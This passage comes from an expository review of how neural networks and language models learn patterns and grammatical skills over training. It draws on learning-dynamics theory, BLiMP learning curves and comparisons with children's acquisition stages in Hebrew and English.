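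The experiment shows that gradient descent can move a network away from nearly correct answers on exceptions while the data stay fixed. But its relevance to verbs is limited in other ways. A child who says "went" has learned that word, whereas the network starts close to the right answers by default. The exceptions in the experiment form one block and all differ from the regular pattern by the same amount, whereas English irregular verbs are scattered among regular ones and change in many different ways. It is also hard to say what rarity would correspond to in verbs, because many irregular verbs are individually very frequent. Finally, the network can give a compromise between two answers, such as an offset of 0.43, while a child has to say either "went" or "goed".

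### Why strong patterns come first

In both examples, the network learns a broad pattern faster than the exceptions to it. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how fast a network learns each pattern in one simple case. Their main example is a deep linear network with two tables of weights, the kind Braun and colleagues used.

The first step in the mathematics is to use singular value decomposition to separate the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its strength, s, measures how much of the overall input-output correlation it accounts for. Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants is a strong pattern because it involves all four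 items and several properties. The difference between the canary and the salmon is weaker because it involves only two items.

The network's progress on a pattern of strength s is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where t is training time, measured in passes through the data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The quantity u(t) is how much of the pattern the network has learned at time t. It starts at a small value u₀, which depends on the initial weights, and ends at s. Setting u(t) equal to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern:

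t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1)

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, with τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the stronger pattern at time ln(3,999)/8 = 1.04 and the weaker one at ln(999)/2 = 3.45. The table compares its progress on both patterns with that of a shallow network, which has only one layer of weights.

| Time | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Either pattern, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
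| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

By the time the deep network has almost finished learning the stronger pattern, it has barely started on the weaker one. The shallow network learns both at the same rate, so the stages come from having two layers.

Each layer's weights change in proportion to the weights in the other layer, so when both are close to zero, neither changes much, however large the error is. As they grow, they speed each other up, until there is little error left to correct. The rate of learning is 2u(s − u)/τ, which is small when u is near 0 and again when it is near s. Smaller initial weights make the transition look more abrupt because they lengthen the wait before it but not the transition itself. With u₀ at one millionth, the two half-learning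 times become 1.90 and 6.91, but going from 10% to 90% of the stronger pattern still takes only 0.55.

The exact solution rests on several assumptions:

- The network has no nonlinear units, and training minimizes squared error with a small learning rate.
- The inputs are uncorrelated with each other.
- The initial weights are small, equally large in both layers, and arranged so that the patterns do not interfere.

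The last condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because simulations that started from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. Saxe and colleagues also found similar behaviour in a nonlinear network trained on one task, though they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

### Errors between one stage and the next

If a network learns patterns one after another, it can make errors along the way that nothing in the data supports. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies its solution to what children learn about animals, plants and other categories. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and they sometimes believe things nobody has told them, such as that worms have bones.

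The network's temporary error about whether a salmon can fly shows how this works. Its prediction is the sum of contributions from the patterns it has learned so far. What all four items have in common contributes +¼, because one item in four can fly. The difference between animals and plants contributes another +¼, because the item that can fly is an animal. The difference between the canary and the salmon contributes −½. After the network has learned the first two patterns, its prediction for the salmon is ½, and learning the third corrects it to 0. The training data stay the same throughout.

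The salmon's curve rises and falls only once. As in Sabatelli's experiment, the network is right at first because it predicts nothing. A U-shaped curve for "went" would need contributions in a different order, with an early pattern that favours "went", a later one that pushes the verb towards -ed, and a third that cancels that push. The theory allows this, since contributions with different signs can produce rises and falls. The network might well learn "went" before the general -ed pattern because the word is so frequent. But Saxe and colleagues did not apply the solution to verbs.

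They also proved that a shallow network never makes such temporary errors if its inputs do not overlap. The verbs in the hand-worked network do overlap, because they all use the shared weight. Although that network is shallow, its irregular verb went to +0.76 before coming down to −1 when all 22 verbs were present from the start. Temporary errors can therefore come either from layers that learn patterns at different times or from similarity between the items. Real verbs resemble each other in sound and meaning, so these two mechanisms could both cause temporary errors in a language model.

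### Where the theory holds

Stages of this kind also occur outside linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analyzed several other designs, including simplified versions of attention. An attention layer has parts called heads, which work side by side. In all these designs, the network can settle for a while on a solution that a smaller network could express, then improve quickly as it starts using one or a few more units or heads. In this account, a solution is simple if it needs few units.

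The delays have different causes in different designs. In linear networks, they occur because some patterns in the data are stronger than others. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths equal, the network learned everything in one jump. In simplified attention, the delays occur because the initial weights are random, and the head that starts with the largest weights grows much faster than the others. Making the pattern strengths equal shortened these delays but did not remove them. Adding heads also shortened them, which suggests that stages may be less distinct in larger models.

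Large initial weights weaken the stages in all these designs. Networks of the type Sabatelli used probably do not go through such stages in general, so his dip needs another explanation.

The order in which a model learns depends on the training method as well as the text. Gradient descent is the basic method, but developers usually use a modified version called an optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Muon adjusts each update so that all its component directions are equally large. With a simplified version of Muon, a linear network learns every pattern at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first. A pattern of strength 4 would take about twice as long as one of strength 1, whereas under gradient descent it takes less than a third as long. With the full version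 of Muon, an image classifier also began to use two cues together, but with ordinary gradient descent it learned them more nearly one after the other. Two language models trained on the same text with different optimizers might therefore learn grammar in different orders.

The theory has passed one test on real text. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied word2vec, a method that gives each word a list of numbers based on which other words occur near it. They simplified it slightly to make its equations solvable, and calculated the strength of each pattern from word counts in Wikipedia. Training this version on two billion words of Wikipedia then produced the patterns one at a time, in order of strength, much as predicted. The strongest three corresponded to biography, government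 and geography. The original word2vec behaved similarly, though its stages overlapped a little.

These are the main topics of an encyclopedia, and speech to children would presumably give different ones. The method also ignores word order, so it cannot show when a network learns grammar.

### Simple statistics before complicated ones

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied what networks use at each point in training. They trained an image classifier on artificial pictures that preserved, for each class of object, only the average value of every pixel and the way pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, this network was as accurate on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on two closer imitations matched the one trained on photographs for about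 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, the network trained on photographs seems to have used little beyond pixel averages and the relationships between pairs of pixels.

The equivalent for text is how often words occur, alone and in combination. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved this equivalence, then tested checkpoints of the Pythia language models on two kinds of random text. They drew each token according to its overall frequency in the first kind, and according to only the token before it in the second. The models' loss reached its lowest point on the first kind of text and then, somewhat later, on the second, both within the first few hundred training steps. The random seed made very little difference.

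The loss on both kinds of nonsense then rose until about step 1,000, before falling again in most of the models. This is another temporary decline in performance with constant training data, but it is hardly an error, because a model that has begun to learn how sentences work assigns more probability to sentences and so predicts random words less well. Belrose and colleagues think the models later recovered because they learned to use the preceding text to detect that it was nonsense and adjust their predictions.

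In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) looked beyond pairs of words to larger groups. They made imitations of a collection of simple stories in which at most 3, 9 or 33 words could jointly affect each other. They then trained a model to fill in hidden words in the real stories and tested it on the imitations. The model stopped improving on the 3-word imitation after about 10,000 steps and on the 9-word one after about 30,000, but it was still improving on the 33-word one at step 100,000. A GPT-style model showed the same order although its overall loss fell smoothly, so learning can happen in stages even when the loss curve is smooth.

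These imitations are imperfect, since the sampling method may leave traces of the original stories. They also limit how many words a relation can involve, but not how far apart those words can be. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the agreement involves only "keys" and "are", but four words separate them. For evidence on distance, Rende and colleagues cite work by Francesco Cagnetta and others on artificial grammars, where transformers learned relations over longer distances as their training sets grew. This supports the idea that models learn nearby relations first, but using a larger training set is not the same as training for longer.

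### What to expect of language models

The clearest prediction is that early checkpoints should do well on some minimal-pair contrasts before they have learned any grammar, and worse than chance on others. A model that knows little more than word frequencies should behave like Choshen and colleagues' frequency-only model, which was always right on some BLiMP sets and always wrong on others. The low scores should rise once the model takes more context into account. A researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that the model had overgeneralized a grammatical rule, even though it had not yet learned one.

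Models trained with different random seeds should also learn skills in similar orders, at least for skills that depend on strong patterns in the text. This agreement is poor evidence that models have a human-like bias about grammar, because a general bias toward strong and simple patterns would also produce it. A model can improve suddenly on one kind of sentence even when its overall loss falls smoothly.

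The theory is much less informative about which grammatical patterns are strong. Karkada and colleagues could calculate strengths before training began, so their prediction could have failed. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for patterns such as subject-verb agreement in a full language model. Without one, calling whatever a model learns first "simple" explains nothing. The same problem arises with children. English uses the same -s sound for plurals and for verbs like "sings", but in Brown's order children master the plural well before the verb ending. An explanation based on simple statistics would have to show, from counts of what children hear, that the verb ending is the weaker pattern.

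## The order in which models and children learn grammar

If language models learn strong patterns first, models that differ only in their random seeds should learn grammatical skills in similar orders. To check this, researchers have to decide when a model has learned a skill, and the order of two skills can reverse depending on the definition they choose. Comparing models with children is even harder, because researchers usually judge children by what they say and models by which of two sentences they give a higher probability.

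### When a skill counts as learned

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?*, define a skill's acquisition time as the number of training steps a model takes to reach 90% of its final accuracy on that skill. Other researchers use a fixed threshold, such as 80% in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026).

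Suppose a model's accuracy on skill A rises from 50% to 60% in the first 1,000 steps and then stops, while its accuracy on skill B climbs steadily from 50% to 95% over 10,000 steps.

| Criterion | Skill A | Skill B | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of final accuracy | Step 400 | Step 7,900 | A |
| Fixed threshold of 55% | Step 500 | Step 1,100 | A |
| Fixed threshold of 65% | Never | Step 3,300 | B |

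The 90% rule puts A first because A needs an accuracy of only 54%, while B needs 85.5%. In effect, the rule measures how soon a skill stops improving, so a skill that hardly improves can appear to be learned early. If the final accuracy is 55%, the rule requires 49.5%, which an untrained model can reach by guessing. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the choice of threshold can change the order, and here 55% and 65% give opposite orders.

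By the 90% rule, subject-verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills that Evanson and colleagues' models learned, while the skill tested with long-distance questions was among the first. The researchers suggest that when a skill's final accuracy is low, its threshold is low too, so random fluctuations can carry the model's accuracy over it early.

Researchers who study child language also have to choose a criterion, and Brown's criterion for mastering a morpheme has come under scrutiny. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) replaces it with two newer benchmarks that apply equally to children's speech and models' text, and uses them to compare how two-year-olds and 45 small models use determiners, words like "a" and "the". No model trained on an amount of text comparable to a child's input met both benchmarks, but two models trained on far more did.

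Once every skill has an acquisition time, researchers can rank the skills and compare two runs. For n skills without ties, the usual rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a skill's places in the two runs. Suppose the second run swaps the first two of five skills and also the last two. Four skills have then moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

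Choshen and colleagues correlate the performance vectors of two checkpoints, where each vector lists a checkpoint's accuracies on the 67 BLiMP sets. If one model scores 90%, 70% and 50% on three sets and another scores 80%, 60% and 40%, the correlation is 1, because both are strong and weak on the same sets. This measure requires neither acquisition times nor a threshold. But a single vector shows only which skills are stronger at one moment, so researchers have to compare vectors throughout training to learn anything about the order in which skills develop.

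### Steps, words or perplexity

A training step is one update of the model's weights, and the amount of text per step varies by study. Each step used about 8,000 tokens in Evanson and colleagues' study and about 100,000 in Muckatira and colleagues', so by step 1,000 the models in the second study had been trained on about twelve times as much text.

Counting words removes that difference but doesn't account for repetition. Many studies comparing models with children come from BabyLM, a competition to train good models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that most models in this research go through their training text three to ten times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has in one sense been trained on a billion words. The competition's organizers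 argued that people can also return to what they remember hearing, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers did not justify treating memory as repeated exposure.

Training on new text has a different effect from repeating the same text. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which tests Romanian models on 50 grammatical phenomena, found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training text, even when the number of updates is held constant. If going from 10 million to 100 million words adds five percentage points, gaining another five would take a total of a billion words.

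Researchers have no agreed way to convert a model's training into a child's age. Children's monthly input varies so much that 10 million words could correspond to ten months of experience or to more than eight years. Bazin and colleagues add that researchers disagree about what the training text should contain. The model that won the 10-million-word track of the third BabyLM competition had no speech to children in its training text.

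Researchers can use perplexity to compare models that learn at different speeds, by matching checkpoints that predict text equally well. Children, however, have no perplexity score. Matching also removes differences in pace, so agreement at matched perplexity means that two models pass through similar states, but not that they take equally long to reach them.

### How similar models are to each other

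Choshen and colleagues trained four small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, and one larger GPT-2, on about three billion words from Wikipedia and books. They also trained two versions of Transformer-XL, a related design, and trained more copies of the small GPT-2 on film subtitles, news and web pages. For comparison, they used published BLiMP results for fully trained models and for people.

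The performance vectors of the four small models were unrelated before training but very highly correlated after 10,000 steps, when the models still predicted text poorly. The vectors of the small and larger GPT-2 models correlated above 0.9 at matching perplexities. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, but the effect shrank as training went on.

The models also agreed on individual sentence pairs, with an average kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning complete agreement. Two models that each get two-thirds of the pairs right would agree on 56% of them by chance, and on about 92% with a kappa of 0.83.

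Choshen and colleagues propose that learning is roughly one-dimensional, so that a model's average score largely predicts which skills it has. As the small model trained, it most resembled a given checkpoint of the larger model when their average scores were about equal, and resembled it less after that. Its correlations with finished models, including an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one word at a time), were between 0.6 and 0.8. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, also supports the proposal. It ranked finished models on each grammatical phenomenon and found that the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.58. This means that a pair of models came in the same order on two phenomena about 79% of the time.

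Some of the correlation between performance vectors could come from the 15 BLiMP sets on which a model that uses only word frequencies scores 100% or 0%. If two networks shared only those extreme scores, and their accuracies on the other 52 sets varied independently around 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, their performance vectors would still correlate at about 0.77. Real networks don't keep such extreme scores for long, but the example shows why a high correlation alone doesn't establish that networks learn grammar in the same order.

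A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it by counting how often such sequences occur. Like the neural models, it has access to word frequencies, but its performance vector was not especially similar to that of a GPT-2 checkpoint with the same average score. The neural models therefore share something beyond a tendency to favour common words. Choshen and colleagues call it an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn some generalizations rather than others. Such a bias need not be specific to grammar.

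Different contrasts are difficult for people and models. The correlation between the networks' accuracies and human accuracies rose during training but levelled off below 0.5. Every fully trained neural model was more similar to the small GPT-2 than people were. A network may therefore rely partly on cues that people don't use, even where both choose the right sentence.

### From word frequency to word order

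To find out what the networks use at each point in training, Choshen and colleagues compared them with simpler models. At the start of training, the small GPT-2's performance vector correlated strongly with the frequency-only model's, but this similarity quickly faded. On three of the eight sets where the frequency-only model scores zero, the network also started at zero and then improved.

They then trained two restricted versions of the network. One, called a bag-of-words model, received the earlier words in the text but not their order, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The other had the same restriction and received only the last five words. Early in training, the ordinary network resembled these two more than it resembled models that count ordered sequences. Later, it resembled the sequence-counting models more. It also came to resemble the five-word version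 less than the one without a limit, which suggests that it gradually used more distant context.

This evidence is indirect, since two models can have similar strengths and weaknesses for different reasons. But it agrees with the Pythia models' results on random text. Choshen and colleagues trained a Transformer-XL that followed the early part of the sequence but did not clearly shift away from the bag-of-words model, perhaps because it never reached the later part of learning.

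Sentence length and the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure were both poor predictors of how difficult it was for the networks. Depth was the worse predictor at first but the better one by the end, which fits the idea that structure begins to matter later.

The morphological sets, which test things like "these dogs" against "these dog", improved gradually together and reached a median accuracy of 85%. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the network learned something that these sets share. The sets may also have improved together because several test the same agreement between determiner and noun, with and without an adjective. Most of them depend on words that are close together, so getting better at predicting nearby words would raise accuracy on these. Accuracy on the sets on the border of syntax and semantics mostly stayed near 50%, while the sets in the broad categories of syntax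 and semantics showed no common pattern. Linguists' categories are therefore only a partial guide to what networks learn together.

### Skills that get worse

On some test sets, Choshen and colleagues' networks scored well at first and then declined, in some cases almost to zero. One such set tests "ever", which needs a word like "not" before it. A model can pass by preferring "not ever" to "probably ever", using only counts of neighbouring words. A high early score on this set is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, and the later fall doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost such knowledge.

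In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) looked at how common such declines are. They trained four very small models, with 3 to 11 million weights, on 10 million or 100 million words of BabyLM text, and also examined six Pythia models. They tested each model at 19 points during a single pass through its text, and classified the learning curve for every BLiMP set by eye, aided by fitted curves.

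| Shape of the learning curve | Small models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early improvement, then level | 33% | 46% |
| Slow start, sudden improvement, then level | 12% | 13% |
| Dip followed by recovery | 12% | 4% |
| Little or no change | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting decline, or never settles | 27% | 22% |

More than a fifth of the curves ended in a decline or never settled, even in the Pythia models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also found pairs of curves that were almost mirror images, one rising as the other fell, especially for subject-verb agreement and for sentences with a missing element, such as questions. The average of two such curves is nearly flat, so averaging over related sets can hide these changes.

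If a model prefers one verb form regardless of the subject, its accuracy on singular and plural subjects will move in opposite directions as the preference changes. For example, a model that chooses the plural verb in 80% of pairs will get 80% right when the subject is plural and 20% right when it is singular, for an average of 50%. As the preference weakens, the first score falls and the second rises. Evanson and colleagues observed something like this in their models, which strongly favoured plural verbs early in training. Accuracy on plural verbs rose and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs did the opposite.

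The same mechanism could explain some of the dips in the table. A dip followed by recovery can come from U-shaped learning or from a changing preference for common words or endings. To show that a model has overgeneralized, researchers would need to identify the wrong pattern it was using, as the past-tense studies did by counting forms like "goed" separately.

Fully trained models still fail on some grammatical contrasts. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, averages 84% on BLiMP, compared with 96% for people, but scores only about 50% on a set that contrasts sentences like "It's herself who Anna blamed" and "It's herself who blamed Anna". A small GPT-2 trained on up to ten billion tokens first improved on this set and then got worse.

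### How the text affects the order

If models learn a construction late or never because it is rare in their text, adding examples should help. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested this with a GPT-2 of 124 million weights, trained for 20 passes on 100 million tokens of web text. For each of the nine BLiMP sets on which it scored below 50%, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with generated passages that contained the construction, which added about 3,000 relevant sentences.

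Accuracy improved on eight of the nine sets. On the "herself" contrast it rose from 37% to 79%, well above the score of Llama-3 70B. About 30 examples, each shown to the model 20 times, were enough to raise it to 72%. Replacing 1% of the text with unrelated generated passages raised it only to 45%. On another set, which tests where "only" must appear in a sentence for "ever" to be acceptable, accuracy rose from 21% to 69%.

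These results show that the model could learn most of these contrasts if the text provided examples. It is unclear how general the learning was, because the added sentences followed the same grammatical templates as the test sentences. Two of the eight sets that improved still remained below 50%. The ninth set, which tests whether a reflexive like "himself" refers to the right noun when a closer one is present, did not improve.

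Muckatira and colleagues examined exposure on a finer scale by identifying, for each BLiMP pair, the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the words needed to judge it. They then checked whether the correct or incorrect form of the phrase occurred in the roughly 200 million tokens of their models' training data. In five phenomena, a model with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose phrase occurred in the data than on the others. The delay was short for regular subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular participles. Larger and smaller models generally showed a delay too.

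The time at which a model learns "agreement" thus depends on which words the test uses. It is less certain that seeing the exact phrase caused the earlier success. Phrases that occur in the text tend to contain more common words, and the random splits that Muckatira and colleagues used as a control matched only the number of pairs, not how common the words were. Some phrases may have appeared in the text only after the model had reached 80%. Muckatira and colleagues also excluded a sixth phenomenon that showed no delay, which slightly favours the effect.

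Word order seems to have less influence on the overall course of learning. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) rearranged English and Japanese text into word orders unlike those of natural languages and trained models on the original and rearranged text, with three seeds each. On test sentence pairs rearranged in the same way, the models trained on rearranged text followed similar learning curves to those trained on natural text and did only slightly worse. A larger difference would be expected if the course of learning came mainly from a human-like preference for natural grammars. However, the curves are averages over all the test sets, so they could hide changes in the order in which models learn individual skills.

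### Three stages in Hebrew

Most comparisons between these results and children rely on work by Naama Friedmann and her colleagues on Hebrew. Linguists represent the structure of a sentence as a tree, with the verb and its inflection in the lower part and elements such as question words higher up. Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi (2021), in *Growing trees*, propose that children acquire the tree from the bottom up:

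- First come simple sentences, such as "The boy sang".
- Then come most questions with words like "what" and "who", yes/no questions, and sentences that begin with an adverb.
- Last come relative clauses ("the boy that sang"), "why" questions, clauses inside other clauses ("She knows that he sang"), and sentences that put a topic first ("That song, I know").

Children master relative clauses like the one in "the boy that the grandmother hugs" even later. In this example, a second noun, "the grandmother", comes between "the boy" and the verb he is the object of. Friedmann and colleagues treat this difficulty as separate from the growth of the syntactic tree, because children already produce other relative clauses by then.

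The evidence includes speech samples from 54 children between the ages of 18 and 71 months, averaging 151 utterances each. A child counted as having learned a structure if it occurred in the sample. This criterion can miss rare structures. If a child can form relative clauses but uses one in only 0.5% of her utterances, a sample of 151 utterances has a 47% chance of containing none. Part of the apparent order might therefore reflect how often children have reason to use a structure.

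An imitation experiment reduces this worry, because every child gets the same sentences. Friedmann and Reznick (2021), in *Stages rather than ages in the acquisition of movement structures*, asked 60 children aged between two and nearly four to repeat 80 sentences each, and again found a set order. They also analyzed 27,696 clauses of spontaneous speech, including recordings of five children over time. Imitation also depends on memory, which could make children seem to learn sentences with several clauses later than they do, but the two methods have different weaknesses.

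Researchers disagree about whether all languages show these stages and what causes them. *Acquisition in Babies and Machines* (Rossi, Formichi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival account, neo-emergentism, in which children start with coarse grammatical categories and gradually divide them. Its supporters point to children learning Catalan, Spanish, Italian, German and Dutch, who produce basic questions and some topic-first sentences very early. On this account, when children learn a structure depends more on its complexity than on its height in the syntactic tree.

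Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026), in *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*, tried to compare theories of how syntax matures by simulating them. They gave a program a set of grammatical rules and about 126,000 sentences of speech to children, from which it estimated how often each rule applies. The program's analyses scored 80.6% against reference analyses when rules became available from the bottom of the syntax tree upwards, 79.9% when all the rules were available at once, and 79.5% when rules for interjections and other conversational material came first. These differences were small but consistent. The conversational-first order also withheld most of the rules for verb phrases until the end, which Marcheva-Nash and colleagues think is the likelier reason for its lower score. Because the researchers imposed each order, the simulation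 shows which one helps this program learn, but not which one children or language models would follow on their own.

### Do models go through the same stages?

Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models, each with a different seed, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every 100 steps they ran 96 tests, most of them from BLiMP. By the end of training, all the models scored above 50% on 64 of the tests. On those 64, the rank correlation between two models' acquisition times averaged 0.743. By a standard approximation, two models would put about three quarters of the pairs of skills in the same order, which is a clear tendency but far from a fixed sequence. Shuffling the ranks 1,000 times never produced a correlation close to 0.743.

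They then selected one test for each of Friedmann's stages:

| Stage | What the child says | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple sentence | Make subject and verb agree in a simple sentence |
| 2 | A question with a word like "what" | Make subject and verb agree in a question |
| 3 | A relative clause | Make subject and verb agree across a relative clause |

In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy passed 55% on the three tests in the order in which children learn the skills. Three skills can come in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

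This greatly overstates the evidence, because the 48 models have the same design and learned from the same text, so they are not independent. If the design and text determine the order, all 48 will show it, and the experiment provides a single order to compare with children's. A single order of three skills would match children's by chance one time in six. The 46 models show only that the order is stable across seeds.

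The result also depends on the threshold. Agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills acquired under the 90% rule, which Evanson and colleagues used for the correlation of 0.743, but the first under the 55% rule. This is the same reversal as in the example of skills A and B, and it affects the test that represents the children's first stage. The fixed 55% threshold seems more sensible for a comparison with children, since a child counts as having a structure when she begins to use it, but 55% is barely better than guessing.

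Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has learned a sentence structure. A child who says "the boy that I saw" has produced a relative clause, but a model that picks "sings" over "sing" after such a clause has shown only that it can choose the right verb form, which it may do without representing the clause. The relative clauses in the models' third test contain a second noun, which places them in Friedmann's additional, later group. The test therefore does not match the stage exactly, although the order is unchanged.

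The strongest reason for doubt comes from Evanson and colleagues' own check. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will be right on "The cat near the lady is hungry", where both nouns are singular, but wrong on "The cat near the ladies is hungry". On sentences where this shortcut fails, their models never scored above 50% in the relative-clause test and barely reached 50% in a related test that the researchers placed in stage two. A model could score 80% on the easy half of such a test and 40% on the hard half, average 60%, and count as having learned the skill. At least for the third stage, then, the models passed without learning the syntax the stage is supposed to represent.

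A GPT-2 fully trained on far more text scored above 75% on the hard cases, so models of this kind can learn them. A more informative test would find the order in which such a model learns the hard cases alone. Evanson and colleagues point out that simple sentences are both more common and less complex than sentences with relative clauses. Either property could explain why models and children learn simple sentences first, and separating the two would require controlling how often each structure occurs in the training text.

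For a broader comparison in Italian, Rossi and colleagues wrote 8,900 grammatical sentences of 17 types and measured how improbable each was under four models. Sentences from later stages were generally less probable. After an adjustment for sentence length, Friedmann's three stages significantly predicted all four models' scores, while the two stages of the neo-emergentist account did not. They also tracked one model over repeated passes through its training text, which consisted of three million tokens of speech to children. The model distinguished the first stage from the second most sharply, and the gap between the second and the third gradually narrowed.

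Individual sentence types fit the order in children less well. "Why" questions belong to Friedmann's last stage but were among the easiest for all the models, whereas simple sentences with an object, which children say early, were surprisingly hard. This may be partly due to the measure, since a sentence can be unexpected because of its words or lack of context even if the model handles its structure perfectly. "Why" questions may also be easy to predict because so many questions start with "why". Rossi and colleagues did not use minimal pairs, which control for most of these influences because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words.

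Bazin and colleagues cite two objections to minimal pairs. The first is that people can judge a sentence without seeing an ungrammatical version next to it, so the test holds models to a lower standard. The second is that a sentence's probability depends more on its meaning than on its grammar. Both objections make it riskier to equate a model's passing the test with a child's first use of a structure, though neither makes the model's order of learning meaningless.

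### All at once or one after another

Two learners can master the same skills in the same order but learn them in different ways. Learning is sequential if a harder skill starts to improve only after the learner has mastered an easier one, and parallel if all skills start to improve together but at different speeds.

Evanson and colleagues concluded that their models learn grammatical skills in parallel. They sorted the 64 tests into early, middle and late groups, and found that the models were improving on 95% of the tests within the first 300 training steps. The rate of improvement differed between the groups. The models also improved at the same time on the three tests that represented the children's stages.

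An early rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has begun to learn the grammar, because word frequencies alone can raise accuracy on some tests. Accuracy can also exaggerate small changes. A model passes a pair however small the margin, so a slight improvement on many pairs can raise the score a great deal.

Skills can also be learned in stages even if they all begin improving early. In the deep linear network of the previous section, the weaker pattern improved from the start but remained almost unlearned until the stronger one was nearly fully learned. This network learns in parallel under Evanson and colleagues' definition, which depends only on whether a skill is improving. It would be more useful to measure how much of one skill a model has acquired when it has half learned another, preferably using the difference in log-probability between the two sentences.

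The parallel between models and children looks weaker for hard cases of agreement. The models learned agreement in simple sentences but scored 50% or lower on relative clauses where agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb form. Training ended too early to show whether they would have learned the harder cases later.

Other studies have found that models begin learning some skills before others. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2 began to distinguish some classes of verbs about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, accuracy on verb meanings rose steadily during the first pass through the text, while accuracy on syntax stayed near chance. This gap appeared with every kind of text but was largest for speech to children.

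Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found what looks like the opposite order. In the Pythia models, preferences for correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", began to develop before 100 million tokens and levelled off between one and ten billion. The models' internal representations of the words kept changing until after 100 billion tokens, and the researchers conclude that models acquire morphology before meaning.

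The two findings need not conflict, because they use very different measures of meaning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured how closely a word's representation resembled its final version, which can go on changing long after a model has learned to use the word correctly. For morphology, by contrast, they tested whether the model already preferred the right form. If they had used the same kind of criterion for both, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed.

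Some aspects of meaning seem to take longer to learn than grammatical form. *CxMP* (2026) tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, a family of models with public checkpoints. Their BLiMP scores reached about 80% by 50 billion tokens and then rose by only one or two points, while their understanding of what particular sentence patterns mean kept improving. An early plateau on BLiMP is therefore weak evidence that a model has finished learning a language. The plateau also limits what BLiMP can show about development, because most of the change happens before many public models' first useful checkpoints.

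It is even harder to tell whether children learn grammar in parallel or in sequence. Friedmann's stages come largely from single samples in which a structure either occurs or does not, which makes even gradual learning look sudden. A child's knowledge of relative clauses could build up for a year before she says one. Recording the same children at short intervals, and testing their comprehension without requiring them to speak, would give a better comparison with a model tested every 100 steps.

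## How learners extend verbs to new sentence patterns and stop

English-speaking children sometimes say things like "don't laugh me" and "you can't happy me". These children are extending the pattern of verbs like "bounce", which work with or without an object, to words that do not allow it. Like "goed", these errors eventually disappear, even though adults rarely correct them systematically. Adults do sometimes repeat what a child has said in its correct form.

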